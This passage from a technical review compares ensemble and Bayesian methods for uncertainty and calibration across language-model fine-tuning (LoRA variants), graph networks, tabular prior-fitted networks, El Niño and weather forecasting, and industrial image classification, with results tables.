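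The student had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single network trained in the ordinary way. It therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that network, with an eighth of the ensemble's parameters. Its average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 62.2%, higher than that of the single network with 1.4 billion parameters.

Much of this gain does not need an ensemble, though. When a single network of 300 million parameters generated the text, the student reached a loss of 3.43, which is about two thirds of the improvement from 3.57 to 3.36. The real text was essential, since a student trained without it had a loss of 4.07, well above its teacher's 3.71.

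The students learned better from text generated by individual members than from text generated by the logit-averaged ensemble. If each member generates an equal share of the texts, the probability of any text in the mixture is the average of the probabilities the members assign to it. So the student in effect learns from averaged probabilities of whole texts, although the reported ensemble loss was computed from averaged logits.

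### Fine-tuning with small added matrices

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model on few examples tends to make it overconfident. The usual fine-tuning method is LoRA, which adds the product of two small trained matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix, as in the LoRA-Ensemble experiments on images.

One can build an ensemble from one frozen model by training a separate pair of small matrices for each member, saving several copies of a pair during one training run, or applying dropout. One can also draw the pairs from a distribution. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around a pair after training, while BLoB learns a Gaussian during training.

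Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, put the randomness into even smaller matrices. Each of LoRA's two matrices gets its own 9 by 9 matrix U of random numbers. A learned transformation first reshapes their Gaussian distribution. For LoRA's matrix A, the method then computes

$$A=T_r\,U\,T_c+\text{noise}$$

where T_r and T_c are learned matrices that expand U to the size of A. It does the same for B, with separate matrices. Each new draw of U gives a new member. Training rewards draws that predict the data well and penalises distributions that move far from the prior. This takes about 23% more time than ordinary LoRA. Averaging two draws takes about 1.5 times as long per prediction, and four draws take 2.8 times as long.

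Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on six multiple-choice question sets. In a separate test, they fine-tuned it on one of these sets, OpenBookQA, and tested it on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. The table gives averages over the six question sets and over the four subjects.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | ECE, shifted | NLL, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
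| One LoRA model | 75.9% | 18.0% | 1.42 | 35.5% | 2.08 |
| One LoRA model, temperature-scaled | 75.7% | 6.4% | 0.60 | 18.2% | 1.41 |
| Dropout | 75.6% | 17.3% | 1.31 | 35.0% | 2.04 |
| Copies from one run | 75.7% | 15.2% | 1.06 | 30.7% | 1.74 |
| Laplace | 76.1% | 4.8% | 0.57 | 17.2% | 1.39 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 77.6% | 5.1% | 0.53 | 19.2% | 1.79 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 draws | 78.0% | 5.0% | 0.56 | 15.2% | 1.28 |

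Bayesian-LoRA cut the ECE by almost three quarters compared with a single uncorrected model. But temperature scaling the single model achieved 90% of that reduction and 95% of Bayesian-LoRA's reduction in NLL. On some tasks, the temperature-scaled model had a lower ECE or NLL than Bayesian-LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA's clearest advantage on ordinary test data was its accuracy, which was two points higher.

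A model can also have a low ECE while making a few very confident mistakes. On the smallest dataset, where each question has two possible answers, Bayesian-LoRA had an ECE of only 4.9%, but its NLL of 0.79 was worse than the 0.69 obtained by always giving each answer a probability of 50%.

On the shifted subjects, Bayesian-LoRA had the best average ECE and NLL, though the Laplace approximation and temperature scaling were better calibrated on engineering. An ECE of 15% is still poor. Assigning 25% to each of the four possible answers yields an NLL of 1.39. Bayesian-LoRA did slightly better than this, the Laplace approximation did about equally well, and the uncorrected model did much worse.

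Temperature scaling should leave accuracy practically unchanged, yet the scaled baseline is listed at 44.4% on engineering and the unscaled one at 41.2%, probably because the two rows come from different training runs. The comparison also omits the most obvious competitor, separately trained LoRA models, which appear only in the cost estimates.

Some of the improvement comes from training with random weights, before any averaging. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, one draw from Bayesian-LoRA had an NLL of 1.71, compared with 1.75 for ordinary LoRA. Averaging two draws reduced it to 1.66. The randomness does matter, because when Lin and colleagues reduced it almost to zero on OpenBookQA, the results were the same as with ordinary LoRA.

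Two other methods from 2025 performed similarly. C-LoRA, which makes the randomness depend on the input, had a lower ECE than Bayesian-LoRA on four of the six tasks but lower accuracy on all six. TFB adds randomness to a finished LoRA model without further training. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was slightly more accurate than Bayesian-LoRA on two sets of science questions, but its ECE was higher on both (6.5% against 3.2% on the harder set).

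Newer models have less calibration error to correct. On the harder science questions, a single LoRA model had an ECE of 4.3% with Qwen3-14B, compared with 26.1% with Llama-2. Bayesian-LoRA reduced Qwen3-14B's ECE to 3.3% and its NLL from 0.43 to 0.27, with no real change in accuracy. Lin and colleagues did not include temperature scaling in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required several draws of the weights.

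### Several weight settings or several answers

Users of language models often ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. The answers differ because the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. The weights stay the same, so this is not an ensemble of network weights, though it resembles one.

Suppose a language model gives a certain answer with 90% probability, but answers it gives with that probability are right only 60% of the time. About 90 of 100 sampled answers will then agree, so the rate of agreement overstates accuracy just as the model's probability does. Drawing more samples estimates the 90% more precisely but does not correct it. Averaging predictions over different weights can lower it, if other weights that fit the training data equally well favour other answers.

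Repeated sampling can still improve accuracy on problems that take several steps. Different chains of reasoning may lead to the same correct answer, and a vote adds up their probabilities, while a single attempt follows only one chain. But if the most probable answer overall is wrong, taking more samples makes it more likely to win the vote.

In a test on competition mathematics, Lin and colleagues always chose the most probable token, so the variation came only from four draws of the weights. With Qwen2.5-14B, the ECE fell from 12.2% for ordinary fine-tuning to 5.8%, and accuracy rose from 49.8% to 51.1%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 10.7%. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the ECE fell from 9.0% to 6.3% and accuracy hardly changed. However, these ECEs measure the calibration of token probabilities in the written solutions, and a model with well-calibrated token probabilities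 can still be overconfident about its final answer.

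## Studies on graph, tabular, climate and industrial data

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs and, more recently, text. On photographs, separately trained networks usually disagree enough for averaging to help. Results on other kinds of data vary much more. Averaging five networks that make predictions on graphs can be barely better than using one, while averaging eight networks that classify pictures of machine parts cut the NLL to less than half that of a single network.

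### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes, such as scientific papers or road sensors, and edges that connect them. A message-passing network makes a prediction for each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. It can also pool the features of all the nodes to make one prediction about the whole graph, such as a molecule.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) compared single message-passing networks with deep ensembles of five, and ran each comparison ten times. The first three datasets in the table are for classification and the others are for regression. For regression, the ECE compares how often prediction intervals contain the true value with how often they should.

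| Dataset | NLL: single | NLL: ensemble | ECE: single | ECE: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer (papers) | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Tolokers2 (online workers) | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| MolHIV (molecules) | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| Artnetviews (web data) | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Chameleon (web pages) | 0.868 | 0.749 | 0.137 | 0.266 |
| QM9, 5% sample (molecules) | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.568 | 0.595 |

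To compare these gains with those on images, Vieira and colleagues raise e to the power of the difference in NLL, which gives the factor by which the ensemble increases the typical probability of the correct answer. The increase was below 1% on the three classification tasks, compared with roughly 20% in the image studies they cite. On the regression tasks, it was 3% to 4% for two datasets and about 13% for Chameleon. Ensembles of ten showed nearly the same pattern.

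No ensemble could reach the 20% target on MolHIV, because a single network already has an NLL of 0.115 and even perfect predictions would raise the likelihood by only 12%. CiteSeer is a better test because a single network has a much higher NLL there, close to that of a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet (0.938 at its best temperature). Averaging five ResNet-50s raised the likelihood on ImageNet by 12%, but the gain on CiteSeer was too small to measure.

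The ensemble also failed on PEMS, where the task is to predict traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network. A single network had an NLL of 2.51 and an ensemble of five had 2.39, a difference well within the variation between single networks. Predicting the mean and variance of the training speeds at every point gave 1.37. The networks were overconfident, and their predictions were too similar for averaging to correct this. A network of the same family trained with variational inference reached 1.32, although it had half as many hidden units per layer. Variational inference was one of the weaker methods on images, so the ranking of methods on images does not hold on PEMS either.

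### Separating accuracy from uncertainty

In regression one can measure how much of a gain in NLL comes from better predictions and how much from better estimates of their uncertainty. Each member m predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The ensemble's mean μ is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu)^2$$

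The second term is the members' disagreement. Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's mean but replaced its variance with either the variance of one randomly chosen member or the first term alone. On Artnetviews and QM9, these replacements lost almost none of the gain, so it came from the more accurate mean rather than the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. On Chameleon, the variance mattered somewhat more.

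This also explains how the NLL and the ECE can move in opposite directions. The intervals on QM9 were probably too wide before averaging, because intervals narrow enough to cause a coverage error of 0.568 would almost certainly have a much worse NLL. Averaging reduced the errors and made the intervals even wider.

The evidence for classification is less direct. Vieira and colleagues found almost no difference between the members' mean NLL and the ensemble's NLL. This difference is the gain itself, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from accuracy. Its near-zero value does confirm that the members gave nearly identical probabilities. Comparing the members and the ensemble at their best temperatures would have been more informative.

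Ensemble members did not disagree more on shifted data. Vieira and colleagues trained on nodes in sparse neighbourhoods and tested on nodes whose neighbours are mostly connected to one another. On Artnetviews, the share of variance explained by the ensemble fell from 0.60 to 0.36, yet the likelihood gain from averaging stayed below 3%. On Tolokers2, the gain stayed below 1%.

### Why networks on graphs agree

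Message passing makes the predictions for neighbouring nodes similar, and Vieira and colleagues proved that this limits disagreement. They measure how rough a set of predictions f is by its energy, the sum of (f_i − f_j)² over all edges. Suppose every member fits the labelled nodes exactly. A member's deviation from the ensemble mean is then zero at those nodes, and if it changes little along each edge, it cannot become large in between. In symbols,

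$$V\le\frac{\rho-E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

V is the variance of the members' predictions, summed over all nodes. ρ is an upper limit on a member's expected energy, and E_min is the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the labels. λ is larger when the unlabelled nodes are better connected to labelled ones. On a chain with a labelled node at each end, λ is 2 with one unlabelled node between them and 0.098 with nine. The same gap between ρ and E_min therefore allows about 20 times as much total variance on the longer chain.

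The bound fits the result on Chameleon, where neighbouring pages often have different values, which allows the members to disagree more. But it is only an upper limit, and it covers predictions about nodes, so it doesn't explain why members also agreed on the two molecule datasets. It also doesn't explain why variational inference did so much better on the road network. Smoothness is a plausible cause of the agreement, but probably not the only one.

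Averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse results than using a single member, so the members must have made nearly the same predictions with different weights.

### Tables

A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained on a large number of synthetic tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table and one unlabelled row, it predicts the missing label in a single pass, without further training. In theory, the best such network returns the posterior average for the process that generated the synthetic tables. Because developers can generate as many tables as they like, one might expect separately trained networks to converge on that answer.

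Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, found that some disagreement between networks remains even with more training data. Once each network had seen about 10,000 synthetic tables, training on more tables kept lowering the error but barely reduced disagreement. Two small TabICLv2-type networks chose different classes on 9.1% of rows at that point and on 7.6% at the largest training size.

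They then tested weight ensembles on 30 real classification datasets. The networks had trained on tables of up to 1,024 rows, so 1,000 labelled rows are within the range they had trained on and 10,000 are beyond it. The table compares deep ensembles, whose members are trained separately, with IVON, a form of variational inference. The deep ensembles had eight members, except for the largest size, which had four. Each number is the percentage by which averaging improved the log-likelihood, compared with the average member for deep ensembles and with the centre of the fitted Gaussian for IVON.

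| Parameters | Separate, 1,000 rows | IVON, 64 draws, 1,000 rows | Separate, 10,000 rows | IVON, 64 draws, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.10 | 2.48 | 2.65 | −0.24 |
| 2 million | 2.89 | 0.65 | 2.56 | −0.04 |
| 7.5 million | 2.67 | 0.44 | 2.82 | −0.14 |
| 9 million | 1.69 | 0.18 | 1.81 | −0.06 |

Training networks separately worked better than sampling around one network at every network size. Sampling came close only for the smallest network, and it did not help at all beyond the training range. Starting sampling chains from the ensemble's members added at most 0.42% to the deep ensemble's gain. This agrees with the image experiments, in which sampling around the members of a large ensemble helped little.

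At 1,000 rows, an ensemble of networks of one size roughly matched a single network of the next size up. This is a weak argument for the ensemble, because eight networks of 2 million parameters have 16 million in total, about twice as many as the 7.5-million-parameter network they match.

Hülskamp and colleagues also trained eight full-size networks of 27.5 million parameters and tested them on a larger collection of 170 classification and 85 regression datasets.

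| | NLL | Brier | Regression error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 0.3621 | 0.2081 | 0.4589 |
| Best member, chosen afterwards | 0.3605 | 0.2073 | 0.4536 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.3592 | 0.2066 | 0.4548 |

Averaging lowered the NLL by 0.8%, which raised the likelihood of the correct answer by only 0.3%. The gain was about the same after each of three training stages, although every member kept improving. Four members gave about 85% of the gain from eight, close to the 86% that the 1/M law predicts.

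The practical benefit may be shorter training. Each member was trained for 27.5% as many steps as the official TabICLv2 network, yet the ensemble's rating in a benchmark of tabular methods was within the official network's margin of error. Hülskamp and colleagues estimate that training the members in parallel takes 37% as long as training the official network but uses about three times as much total computation, and that each prediction takes eight times as much computation. They report log-likelihoods and Brier scores but no ECE for the ensembles, so the effect on calibration alone is unknown.

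### El Niño forecasts

Averaging improved accuracy more in climate prediction, but it worsened calibration. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, each network receives three months of sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds from a climate simulation. It predicts which of four states, from strong La Niña to strong El Niño, the tropical Pacific will be in during each of the next 24 months. The ensembles had 100 members, trained on 20 simulations and tested on 25 others.

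Averaged over all 24 months, each ensemble had better accuracy, NLL and Brier score than every one of its 100 members. Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20 members. But the ensembles had a worse ECE than almost all their members, which were well calibrated individually. As in other ensembles of calibrated networks, averaging raised accuracy without a matching rise in confidence.

The underconfidence was worst for short-range forecasts. For the first three months or so, the ensembles were more accurate than their best member but had a worse NLL and Brier score. This is consistent with Jensen's inequality, which only guarantees that an ensemble's NLL and Brier score are no worse than its members' average. Training one network for all 24 months was partly responsible. When the researchers trained ten separate networks for each of four forecast ranges, the ensembles beat every member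 on all three scores but were still underconfident.

Temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each forecast month brought the ECE of the ensembles into the range of their members and removed the short-range deficit in NLL and Brier score. After scaling, the ensembles were about as well calibrated as single networks and more accurate.

The study also varied the amount of training data by using simulated years up to 1949, 2024 or 2098. Networks trained on more years disagreed less with each other, so averaging helped less.

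The networks trained only on earlier years disagreed more when tested on the warmer climate of the late 21st century. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the individual networks also became slightly more confident, although their predictions got worse. Disagreement therefore signaled the decline on these forecasts when individual confidence did not. Part of the rise in disagreement may be a side effect of the higher confidence, since networks that all predict nearly equal probabilities have little room to disagree. In the natural image shifts that Abe and colleagues studied, by contrast, disagreement rose mainly because the individual networks became less certain.

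### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters already run ensembles, because small errors in the initial state grow quickly. They often score M forecasts x_1, …, x_M of a quantity y with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}|x_m-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}|x_m-x_n|$$

A lower score is better. If two forecasts give 18 and 22 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 21, they score 3 and 1 separately and 1 together.

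In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) built a global forecasting system from three networks with dropout. Each network makes 17 forecasts and draws new dropout masks at every 12-hour step. In 2022 the system had a lower CRPS than the European physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of weather variable and forecast range. Its spread also matched the size of its errors almost perfectly.

Using one network instead of three worsened the CRPS by only 0.8%, compared with 5.2% for using a smaller network and 2.8% for leaving out training on multi-step forecasts. So dropout within one network supplied nearly all the useful variation, whereas on images it rarely matched more than two separate networks. This is probably because Cheon trained the network on the CRPS of two dropout forecasts at a time, which rewards a spread that matches the errors, while ordinary dropout training does not score the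 spread. The three networks were also copies of one network, fine-tuned with different seeds and learning rates, so fully separate training might have improved the CRPS by more than 0.8%.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes a system that pools four separately trained networks. Cheon found its CRPS 6.3% lower than that of *Sonny-ENS*, but the pooled system also uses a finer grid and more than 100 times the training computation, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of separate training.

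Forecasters who cannot retrain a network can still create an ensemble by adding noise to its weights. In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026) did this with four published networks that normally give a single forecast. They multiplied each selected weight by 1 + σξ, where ξ is a standard normal random number and σ is typically a few hundredths. Ten days ahead, the resulting ensembles scored 0.04 to 0.13 below the best purpose-built system on a skill scale derived from the CRPS, which is respectable for a method that needs no training. However, the best part of the network to perturb was different for each of the four. In some ensembles, the noise also raised or lowered a member's values across the whole map, which made the spread of the global average too large.

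### Pictures of industrial parts

Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, tested lower-compute ensembles for sorting parts on a production line. They trained a small network of 80,865 parameters on 5,100 computer-generated images of five parts and tested it on 1,500 others. They tested deep ensembles, snapshot ensembles, BatchEnsemble and a multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network. A MIMO network takes several images at once and classifies each one. At prediction time it receives the same image in every slot, and its outputs are averaged.

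The ensembles had eight members, except for MIMO, which had three. Costs are multiples of the single network's.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Training time | Prediction time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.7% | 0.105 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 98.5% | 0.044 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 97.2% | 0.105 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| BatchEnsemble | 98.7% | 0.050 | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
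| MIMO | 96.6% | 0.106 | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 |

The deep ensemble made about 22 errors on the 1,500 images, compared with about 34 for the single network. Its NLL was 58% lower, a larger reduction than in errors, which suggests that averaging also corrected some overconfidence. Thuy and Benoit measured calibration only by NLL and did not apply temperature scaling, which fits a single number and might have achieved part of the same improvement.

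BatchEnsemble did surprisingly well, given that Zamyatin and colleagues found it almost indistinguishable from a single network. Thuy and Benoit started its scaling vectors at random signs, which Fredsgaard and Schmidt found to increase disagreement between members, and trained it for 50% more passes than the single network. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes, but BatchEnsemble's members disagreed about as much as separate networks on parts that were not in the training data.

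Larger ensembles also helped mainly with those unfamiliar parts. Thuy and Benoit mixed 3,000 images of ten unknown parts with the ordinary test images and kept only the most certain predictions. Of these, about 45% of the single network's were correct, compared with 65% of the deep ensemble's. With four members instead of eight, the ensemble's share of correct predictions was 5 to 8 percentage points lower, although accuracy on the known parts hardly changed.

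### What makes the domains differ

Comparing percentage gains across studies can be misleading because some refer to the NLL and others to the likelihood. The table reports the classification results using the same measure and includes ImageNet for comparison. The ImageNet values are after temperature scaling.

| Data | Members | NLL: single | NLL: ensemble | Reduction in NLL | Gain in likelihood |
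|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5 | 0.938 | 0.823 | 12% | 12% |
| CiteSeer | 5 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0% | 0% |
| Tolokers2 | 5 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 1% | 0.4% |
| Tables, full-size networks | 8 | 0.362 | 0.359 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Industrial parts | 8 | 0.105 | 0.044 | 58% | 6% |

The ensemble members made similar predictions on both graph and tabular data, but the reasons seem to differ. Message passing limits how the graph networks' predictions can vary, while the tabular networks were all trained on the same almost unlimited source of synthetic data.

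More data reduced disagreement among ensemble members in the El Niño experiment, where the architecture stayed the same. But scarce data did not guarantee disagreement elsewhere. Vieira and colleagues deliberately kept only 5% of QM9, and the likelihood gain was only 3%.

Noise in the outcome limits how much averaging can help. El Niño forecasts two years ahead are right only about 35% of the time, against 25% by chance, and much of the remaining error is probably unavoidable. The labels of computer-generated machine parts are exact, so nearly all the loss there comes from the network's error, and averaging removed more than half of it. None of these studies varied the noise while keeping everything else fixed, so the evidence for this part of the explanation is indirect.

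As with images, the members' initial calibration mattered. Averaging the well-calibrated El Niño networks made the predictions underconfident. The road-traffic networks were overconfident, but their predictions were too similar for averaging to help.
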